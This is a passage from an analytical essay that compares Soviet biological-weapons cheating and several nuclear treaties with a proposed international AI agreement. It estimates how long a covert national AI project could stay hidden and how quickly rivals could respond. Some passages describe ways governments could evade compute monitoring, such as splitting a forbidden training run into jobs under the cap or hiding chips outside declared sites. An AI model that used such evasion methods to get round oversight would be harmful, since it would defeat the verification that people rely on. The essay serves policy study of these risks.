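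The next accident was harder to hide. In April and May 1979, between 66 and 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies thought the victims had breathed in spores from a local military laboratory that Western intelligence had already identified as a possible weapons site.

The two governments argued about it throughout the 1980s. Outside experts disagreed too. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted that a leak was to blame. In 1986, Soviet officials in Moscow briefed him in detail on the meat story.

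Meselson could not investigate the outbreak on site until 1992, when Russia let him bring a team to the city. The team interviewed survivors and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. The strip also matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat could not explain. The team concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the anthrax had escaped from the facility.

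So it took about fifteen years to settle the cause of an outbreak that killed more than sixty people in a major city. Even then, the map proved where the anthrax had come from but not what the laboratory was doing with it. The convention allows military laboratories to keep germs for defensive research.

Meanwhile, evidence of a wider programme grew. The United States first formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in January 1984, almost nine years after it took effect. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later took part in all the inspections, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the American and British governments had collected impressive intelligence by the middle of the decade, but that it was still not enough to get the attention of senior policymakers.

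That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Leitenberg and Kelly place the defection late in the year, while Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik described a programme far larger than British and American officials had imagined, and Kelly says later visits to the sites confirmed his account.

Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. As first deputy director of Biopreparat, he had seen much more of the organisation than Pasechnik had, and he said that Russia was continuing parts of the programme. He had also been on the Soviet side when Western inspectors visited in 1991, and he confirmed that their hosts had deceived them.

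Western governments had suspicions before 1975, a strong clue in 1979 and, in 1989, credible testimony from the first defector who could describe the programme from the inside. Moscow publicly confirmed the programme only in 1992. The defector came forward more than fourteen years after the convention took effect, which is longer than *AI 2040*'s agreement has to last.

### How far to trust Alibek

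Alibek published his memoir, *Biohazard*, with Stephen Handelman in 1999. Its subtitle overstates his position by describing him as the man who ran the programme. He was second in command of Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of a military-controlled programme.

Alibek's memoir is most reliable on what he could observe directly in his own job. Inspections and accounts from other former employees support its general picture of a huge weapons effort inside a civilian organisation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who drew on hundreds of interviews, documents and intelligence files, also found that the programme was vast and offensive.

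What the Soviet program could have done in a war is uncertain. Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote of plans to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for them. Alibek could easily have known of a plan without knowing whether the military completed it.

Alibek's account of earlier periods needs even more care. He claims that an epidemic among Soviet troops at Stalingrad in 1942 began when the Red Army used a biological weapon against the Germans and accidentally infected its own men. NTI calls the account compelling but notes that outside experts have challenged it. Alibek did not witness the events, and soldiers in a ruined city could have caught the disease in many other ways.

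The Central Committee documents give much firmer evidence that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme than they do for the details of any one plan. They show that officials were discussing the programme from November 1986. The officials proposed to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. Leitenberg says the documents prove with certainty that Gorbachev knew about the programme. The claim that he approved a billion-dollar plan in 1987 comes from accounts published in 1999, including Alibek's.

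### Private pressure

In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and officials raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the programme existed.

Soviet leaders were privately discussing how to answer. Hoffman (2010) published translations of internal documents that show them debating the cover-up, including a memo of 15 May 1990 to Gorbachev from Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry.

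Washington made some public accusations in 1990 and 1991 but kept most of the pressure private. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and Western governments wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and many other issues. Kelly says the political situation limited how hard these governments could push, though he also thinks no investigation would have been possible earlier.

Gorbachev might not have been able to close the programme even if he had tried. Military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo, and he was losing power to hardliners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991. The documents show that he deceived the West at least to some extent, but outsiders still disagree about how much he did so and how much his own officials deceived him.

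He agreed to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Negotiating the terms took so long that staff had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials used a false quarantine to keep the visitors out of certain rooms. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that weapons-testing equipment was for agricultural projects.

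The Soviet side then wanted to visit America in return. In December 1991 its team saw rusting bunkers and partly dismantled equipment from before 1969, and claimed that these amounted to a weapons programme in storage. The argument was weak, but it allowed Moscow to accuse the United States in turn.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and in April he banned further work on it. That year he also acknowledged that the anthrax in Sverdlovsk had escaped from the military site, the newspaper Dawn reports. He had been the city's Communist Party chief during the outbreak.

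Yeltsin promised to dismiss the military officials who had run the programme, but he left them in their jobs. Some gained control of Russia's biological defence work and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

In September 1992, after further defections, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site. The three countries would arrange visits to military sites later.

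The first exercise under the agreement was an inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute, which Yeltsin ordered and Russian academics held in November 1992. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russians then concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong.

Inspectors then visited four other sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They found large production areas and other features that made little sense for peaceful work, and the visits confirmed what Western intelligence had believed about Soviet violations after 1975. But they did not find what Kelly calls the proverbial "smoking gun". When a suspicious plant shared its grounds with another organisation, the inspectors could enter the other organisation's area only if they gave up a visit elsewhere.

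Russian teams made return visits to three sites in America and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry.

Russia never opened its military laboratories. The talks faded out after Washington did not answer a Russian letter sent in April 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for deliberately making the talks fail and Yeltsin for losing interest. Kelly agrees that Russia's refusal to explain its past or open its military sites was a major reason for the failure, but he adds that the agreement was too ambitious and that all three governments lacked the resolve to continue. Both accounts are plausible. Russia's military wanted to protect the programme, so it would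 have been difficult to expose even with constant attention from Washington, which by then had other business with Moscow.

The inspections also seem to have unexpectedly helped prevent a verification system that might have caught other countries cheating. Members of the convention had been negotiating the system since 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and Kelly thinks the drug industry's bad experience with the inspections contributed to that decision. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the Americans proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate at a conference that December, less than two hours before it was scheduled to close.

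### What Russia may still have

Some of the old programme did end. American and European governments paid to convert sites run by Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture, which gave outsiders enough access to conclude that the sites were doing legitimate work. Three Ministry of Defence laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

After Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission. It now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the convention permits.

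The State Department's April 2025 report says that Russia has an offensive programme and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cites secrecy about past work, incomplete declarations and the renovation of a military institute that once worked on viruses for weapons. These facts are suspicious, but a country could renovate a laboratory for defensive research. American officials may have stronger evidence that they can't publish. In 2014 Leitenberg said there was no way to know whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work.

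In February 2026, European governments reported that someone had used a rare toxin to kill the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Stricker (2026) treats this as a possible violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, discusses it in connection with the Biological Weapons Convention. Even if Russia was responsible, producing a toxin for an assassination requires far less than running a military programme, so the finding is little evidence of what the closed laboratories do.

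Russia makes accusations too, and in May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* cites Germany's failure to submit its annual declaration as support for the suspicion. The convention still has no inspectors who could settle either side's charges.

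### What the cheating gained

The Soviet Union got little military value from the programme. According to Leitenberg, its delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. In 1990 its stockpiles still consisted of traditional agents, although the programme had been expanded mainly to exploit genetic engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) described the programme's delivery systems as sophisticated, but Leitenberg's research is later and more thorough.

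The weapons might still have done terrible harm in a European war, and they could have surprised an enemy unaware of them. But the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and historians can't say when it would have used biological ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* lists the programme's purpose and intended targets among the unanswered questions.

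The programme was also cheap. NTI puts its budget at 100–200 million roubles a year at its height, and Biopreparat's director told an interviewer that biological weapons cost a small fraction of what other weapons did. Getting caught brought little punishment. Western governments complained in private for two years and then helped pay to convert the factories.

In the simple model of cheating, suppose that complying was worth 50 to the Soviet leadership, a successful secret programme 60 and getting caught 45. Cheating would then pay if the chance of success was above one in three. The Soviet leaders had good reason to think it was much higher. If getting caught had been worth 0, the threshold would have risen to 83%. Inspectors and a serious penalty might well have deterred cheating for so small a prize. When the prize is a decisive lead in AI, a penalty that severe raises the threshold in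 the same model only to about 6%.

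## How other broken treaties compare, and what the record says about the scenarios

Biopreparat broke a treaty that had no inspectors. An agreement like *AI 2040*'s would have auditors in every large data centre, so nuclear treaties with inspectors are in some ways a closer comparison. Governments have hidden programmes from nuclear inspectors, argued with them and expelled them. But under one treaty, governments let inspectors in for fifteen years and kept to the limits until the treaty ended.

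Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, borrow three terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang for how states pursue the bomb. A state *hides* if it builds weapons in secret, *sprints* if it races for them openly, and *hedges* if it develops the technology legally in a civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a bomb. A covert AI project is hiding, and an open breakout is a sprint. Hedging breaks no rules, but it shortens a later sprint. Under *AI 2040* every leading country hedges by design, since by the late 2030s each has expert-level AI, a huge stock of chips and a public library of banned methods.

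### Violations that governments hid

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found nothing wrong. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began working to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, partly with equipment it bought abroad. Outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and a defector told them what to look for.

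Iraq also tried a faster route to a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that inspectors had already counted, and to make a single bomb from it within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found all of it in place. American bombing stopped the project in January 1991. The November inspection showed that Iraq had not yet taken the fuel, but it could not show whether Iraq planned to. Inspections of declared data centres would have the same limit, because the centres also hold what a government would need for a sprint.

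UN inspectors had more success with Iraq's biological weapons. According to Smithson, they exposed the programme even though Iraq had hidden it among ordinary laboratories and factories, which showed that biological inspections can work, contrary to the common view. One of their best clues was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Investigators who trace chips through sales records would use much the same method. But the inspectors needed four years to get an admission from Iraq, a defeated country under sanctions, and an undefeated government would probably not accept inspectors with such powers.

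North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but their laboratory tests suggested it had done so in 1989, 1990 and 1991. When they asked to see two waste sites that might settle the question, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

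A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed after the Americans accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was resuming the notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had suspended in 1993, and that it would be out of the treaty the next day. Other countries disputed whether the withdrawal was valid, but this did not slow the weapons programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The drafters of an AI agreement should make sure that a government cannot use up most of its notice period years in advance.

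The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned missile around 2008 and disguised the tests by firing it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles that would not be based on land, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied throughout that the missile's range was over the limit. An AI developer could similarly disguise a forbidden training run by dividing it into jobs that each stay under the cap.

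### Departures in plain sight

The 2015 nuclear deal limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, and to what level, in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits when the United States left the deal in May 2018. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, announcing its steps and calling them reversible. In 2021 it reduced inspectors' access and began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The time it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb fell from about a year to a week or two. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, six years after the first breach.

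New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two countries carried out eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. They halted the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia stopped sharing data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Some people called New START a "zombie" treaty because it still had limits but neither country could inspect the other's weapons.

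The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted talks that included China. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Two of these three leaders would have to negotiate any AI agreement reached soon.

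### A treaty that held

START I, the predecessor of New START, took effect in December 1994 and ran its full fifteen years. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Inspectors made hundreds of visits, and for much of the treaty's life each side kept a permanent team at a missile factory in the other's country. A joint commission discussed complaints. Some were still unresolved when the treaty expired, but American officials judged that Russia had kept to the main limits throughout.

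It held partly because small violations were worth so little. The American negotiator Paul Nitze said in 1988 that verification was good enough if it could catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The hidden project in *AI 2040* uses 0.25% of the world's AI compute. The same share of 6,000 warheads is 15, which would have made no difference to a country that already had thousands. Inspectors could therefore miss quite a lot without endangering anyone. An AI agreement has much less room for error if 0.25% of the world's compute is enough to build something decisive.

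The table compares these cases with Biopreparat. Response times are measured from when there was strong evidence or an open breach, and the dates for hidden programmes are approximate.

| Case | Inspections | Years hidden | How the evidence came | Time until a response | What the violator gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | None until 1991 | 15 | A defector | Months, to a private protest | Weapons of little military use |
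| Iraq's nuclear programme | Declared sites only | 10 | A lost war, then inspectors and a defector | Months, to dismantling | No bomb |
| North Korea | Declared sites, from 1992 | 3 (plutonium) | Laboratory tests of samples | 2 years, to a freeze; over 3 years from withdrawal to UN sanctions | Nuclear weapons |
| Russia and the INF Treaty | Ended in 2001 | 6 | American intelligence on test flights | 5 years, to US withdrawal | New missiles |
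| Iran and the 2015 deal | Extensive, reduced from 2021 | 0 | Iran's announcements and IAEA reports | 6 years, to air strikes | A much shorter route to a bomb, until the strikes |
| Russia and New START | Regular until 2020 | 0 | Russia's announcement | Months, to steps in kind | Freedom from inspection |
| START I | Regular for 15 years | No major violation known | – | – | – |

### Could a project stay hidden for a decade?

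The covert project in *AI 2040* would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. Biopreparat went about fifteen years without conclusive exposure, and Iraq hid its nuclear programme for about ten while inspectors were visiting the country. A decade of secrecy is therefore possible, but its likelihood is harder to judge.

The four programmes that governments hid stayed secret for a total of about 34 years, and all four were exposed. That is an exposure rate of about 12% a year. At that rate, a project that needs 14 years has a 17% chance of staying hidden until it finishes. The chance is 50% for a project that needs 5.5 years, which an optimistic engineer might estimate, and 2% for one that needs 30 years.

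If a covert effort has a 17% chance of staying secret for 14 years and a 50% chance of moving fast enough, its chance of doing both is about 9%. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert effort has less than a 10% chance of success, though four cases are far too few for a precise figure.

The way the evidence came to light is less encouraging. Ordinary inspections of declared sites produced the main evidence only in North Korea. In the other cases it came from a defector, a lost war and intelligence agencies that watched missile tests. A hidden AI project has no missile to test, so its discovery would depend much more on human sources, purchases and electricity use. Human sources have long provided good information about Soviet biological weapons. Zilinskas writes that German officers questioned Soviet prisoners during the Second World War about the secret laboratories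 of the 1930s and learned a great deal, although some of it was wrong.

A hidden AI project could also employ far fewer people than Biopreparat, which had about 9,000 key scientists and engineers and one revealing defection in almost fifteen years. That is roughly one defection per 130,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project with 500 researchers would have one about every 260 years on average.

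But most of those 9,000 could not have revealed much. If only 100 of them knew enough to matter, the rate was one defection for every 1,450 person-years of work, and a project with 500 well-informed researchers could expect one within three years. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many people understand what they are working on. Biopreparat kept that number low by dividing its work among teams that were not allowed to talk to each other. Dividing the work this way might be difficult for AI researchers who had to combine everything into one system, and their leaders would have to choose between secrecy and speed.

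Suspicion usually came well before proof. American agencies suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme before 1975, and they accused North Korea of enriching uranium eight years before it showed its centrifuges to a visiting American scientist. Governments often had only ambiguous evidence for years, as the United States might if China diverted chips. They could wait because one more missile or germ laboratory would not make a rival all-powerful. A government that believed a hidden AI project might do so would find the same uncertainty much harder to tolerate.

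### Inspectors learn from their failures

By 2040 in the scenario, better detection has convinced everyone that no covert project exists. Nuclear inspection has improved too, but Allison and Herzog observe that the big improvements came after crises. Cold War fears led the United States to build its first spy satellites. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely in countries that accept it. The exposure of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led to better use of trade and shipping data.

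They fear that AI will help hiders more quickly than it helps inspectors. Companies improve general-purpose AI because customers pay for it, and a model that is good at engineering is also useful to someone designing centrifuges. Inspection agencies have smaller budgets and can take years to approve a new tool. Allison and Herzog represent the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to avoid detection at time t, and D is others' ability to detect it. When P minus D is positive, hiding is likely to succeed. P starts at 20 and D at 50. P then rises along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower later, while D stays level between sudden jumps. If P doubled every two years and no crisis prompted a jump in D, hiding would have the advantage in less than three years. The starting values are arbitrary and the index is not meant to predict anything, but it illustrates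 how quickly a 30-point lead in detection could disappear if concealment improves continuously and detection improves only after a crisis.

Inspectors in *AI 2040* are better placed in one respect, because they can use enormous numbers of expert AIs while a hidden project has few chips to run its own. But a government that cheats also has plenty of permitted AIs, and could ask them for help with tasks that seem harmless, such as planning a power supply or checking its own accounts for errors.

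Better detection also carries a risk. Allison and Herzog think a sudden improvement could force a state that is hiding a programme to pause it, abandon it or sprint. Iraq's crash programme is a partial example, because Iraq turned to the faster route when it expected a war. In *AI 2040*, reliable lie detectors might arrive in the late 2030s, when the accumulated chips have made a sprint shortest. A government with a secret project would then know that exposure was coming and that it had one last chance to win. The countries could reduce this risk too by repeating the scenario's first-year amnesty for hidden chips before each major new detection method came into use.

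### Would anyone respond within days?

Mutually assured compute destruction, under which the two countries can wreck each other's data centres, may need a response within days. None of the governments in the table responded that quickly. The fastest responses took months and were also the mildest or the easiest to carry out. Britain and America complained to Moscow in private, UN inspectors dismantled the equipment of a country that had just lost a war, and America stopped sharing data after its treaty partner had already done so.

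The choice facing a victim of AI breakout would probably most resemble the one the United States faced over North Korea in 1994. American officials had plans to bomb North Korea's main nuclear site and believed the attack would work. But they expected the North to retaliate against South Korea, whose capital was within range of its artillery, and the United States negotiated a freeze with the North instead. The bombing of Iran in 2025 also fits this pattern. By then, six years after Iran's first breach, its allies and air defences were much weaker, so attacking was less dangerous. Under MACD, the harm to the retaliating country would never fall in this way, because that country would also lose its own data centres.

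Governments can move faster when they think delay would be disastrous. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. It took effect ten days after the photographs. No treaty banned the missiles, but the crisis suggests how fast a frightened government can act on clear evidence. Even ten days could be too slow late in an AI agreement, since Forethought warns that a secret project could have superintelligence within a week.

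The Americans in 1962 also had photographs that most people found convincing. They had much weaker evidence in 1998, when they suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. It took until May 1999 to arrange an inspection, and the inspectors found empty tunnels. If the United States had bombed the mountain within days, it would have started a war over nothing. The slow response was right, but a system fast enough to stop a late intelligence explosion would have no time for such an inspection.

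Only some of the past delays are evidence against MACD. Nobody had agreed in advance what to do about a Soviet germ factory, whereas the AI agreement would specify the punishment and install the means of carrying it out. The encrypted messages that keep the chips running could stop within hours. Preparation would speed up the response, but it would help less with deciding whether the evidence is good enough and whether the punishment would do more good than harm. In the INF case, the United States took about four years after its public accusation to get all its NATO allies to endorse the finding.

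New START suggests that smaller punishments would be easier to use. The American response required little sacrifice and matched what Russia had done, so there was not much to debate. But it didn't bring Russia back, and a government that was deliberately leaving an AI agreement might be just as willing to lose access to the other side's data.

### How long agreements last

Alexander considers the deal's decay a bigger danger than a secret project, and the treaties here support his view. North Korea's membership of the NPT, the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and New START all ended openly, even when secret cheating came first. In *Introducing Plan A* he also notes that START and New START together lasted for decades, which makes them the best precedent for an agreement that must last from 2029 to 2040.

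Four of these agreements limited particular weapons or nuclear activities between named parties. START I lasted its full 15 years, New START lasted 12 before its suspension, the INF Treaty lasted 31, and the Iran deal lasted a little over two before the United States left. Together, they were in force for about 60 years and had three early breakdowns, or 5% a year. At that rate, an agreement has about a 40% chance of breaking down within ten years. If the INF Treaty is counted as seriously impaired from Russia's first banned test, the ten-year chance rises to about 47%, almost the same as the AI Futures Project's estimate of 48% for its agreement.

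The match is weak evidence, because a different choice of four treaties would give a different result. Still, it suggests that the project made its estimate as if the agreement were an ordinary arms control treaty. The AI agreement would require far more than any of the four treaties did, including foreign control over most of each country's new industry, but both countries would also gain more from it than they did from limits on missiles.

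The breakdowns also had causes that better inspections could not have removed. Putin cited the war in Ukraine when he suspended Russia's participation in New START. The United States left the Iran deal after a change of president, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. An AI agreement could similarly end over Taiwan, tariffs or an election, even if every chip was accounted for. The scenario focuses heavily on the risk of China cheating, but the United States was the first to leave the Iran deal and formally ended the INF Treaty.

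Dispute procedures helped somewhat. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the treaty's consultative commission was "all-important" and that every American–Russian nuclear arms treaty had one. In a critique of the AI Futures Project, 1a3orn asks whether the plan, which has no such procedure, amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A commission would be an easy way to answer part of that criticism, because it could settle whether a broken sensor was an accident, as the START commissions settled many technical questions. But New START's commission could not save the treaty once Russia no longer wanted it.

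When New START expired, neither the United States nor Russia was suddenly able to defeat the other. Both could put more warheads on their missiles, but this would take time, and each could already destroy the other. An AI agreement that expired with a large compute overhang would leave both sides much less time to negotiate a replacement.

### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can count chips but not pathogens. A vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within weeks, so an inspector who counts vials learns almost nothing. Chips do not multiply, and only a few factories can make the best ones, which makes them more like plutonium and enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear inspectors concentrate on these materials because the last stages of making a bomb can happen in a small laboratory, where they are hard to observe. The difference between chips and pathogens supports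 *AI 2040* and is a good reason to expect a covert AI project to be easier to find than Biopreparat.

But the advantage shrinks over time. The minimum amount of material a bomb needs is fairly stable, and the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure. But the number of chips a dangerous AI needs will fall as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller stocks to provide the same protection.

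The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors also makes Biopreparat too gloomy a precedent, but only for part of the problem. Auditors would make cheating much harder at declared data centres. But Iraq had inspectors at its declared sites and ran its secret programme elsewhere, and the hidden 1% of chips would also be outside the declared sites. *AI 2040*'s search for them, using sales records, satellites and rewards for informers, is much closer to what inspectors could do in Iraq after 1991 than before.

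None of the violations in the table would have given the violator a decisive advantage. Anthrax would not have let the Soviet Union dominate the world, and Russia's new missile added to forces that could already reach every city in Europe. Leaders cheated anyway for modest gains, so they might be much more tempted if cheating would let them defeat every rival. North Korea accepted years of isolation and hunger to get a weapon that it believed would keep its government in power. This suggests that ordinary sanctions would not stop a government that expected AI to bring it far more than survival.

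Higher stakes would also change what the other side does. British and American intelligence agencies struggled to interest senior politicians in Soviet germ weapons during the 1980s. Politicians who thought a hidden AI project could end their country's independence would pay for many more spies and analysts, and would probably tolerate more friction with the suspected country. A large prize therefore makes cheating both more likely and more likely to be caught, but the temptation seems to grow faster. In the simple model of cheating, a decisive prize lowered the chance of success needed to make cheating worthwhile from 40% to 2.6%, so better detection would have to make success about fifteen times less likely to offset the larger prize.

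In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls the danger that superintelligence poses to its owner an "extreme disanalogy" with nuclear weapons. That danger should make cheating less attractive, but biological weapons also endanger their makers, and this did not easily deter Soviet leaders. Zilinskas describes a scientist at a secret institute who unknowingly infected himself with plague in 1937, travelled to Moscow to report on his work, and infected two other people. All three died, and the government responded by moving the institute to an island. The Soviet biological weapons programme also continued to grow after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979.

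Those accidents threatened some Soviet citizens but not the Soviet government, so they are only a partial guide to how leaders would treat a risk to themselves. But they show that a government can respond to a dangerous accident by adding precautions and carrying on. Leaders who had a scare with a secret AI might likewise order their engineers to contain it better.

Undiscovered violations matter at least as much as any of these differences, and the table cannot include them. If a fifth government had hidden a programme for 30 years without ever being found out, the five programmes would have had four exposures in 64 years of hiding. The yearly chance of exposure would then fall from about 12% to about 6%, and the chance of staying hidden for 14 years would rise from 17% to 41%.

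A list of broken treaties also leaves out most of the promises that governments kept. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Most members of the NPT have never seriously tried to build one, and a table that included those members would make agreements look much more reliable. Kokotajlo sees the treaty as a partial precedent for his plan, because the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. But the NPT let the United States keep its nuclear weapons while nearly everyone else promised never to have any, whereas *AI 2040* would require the United States to let China catch up.
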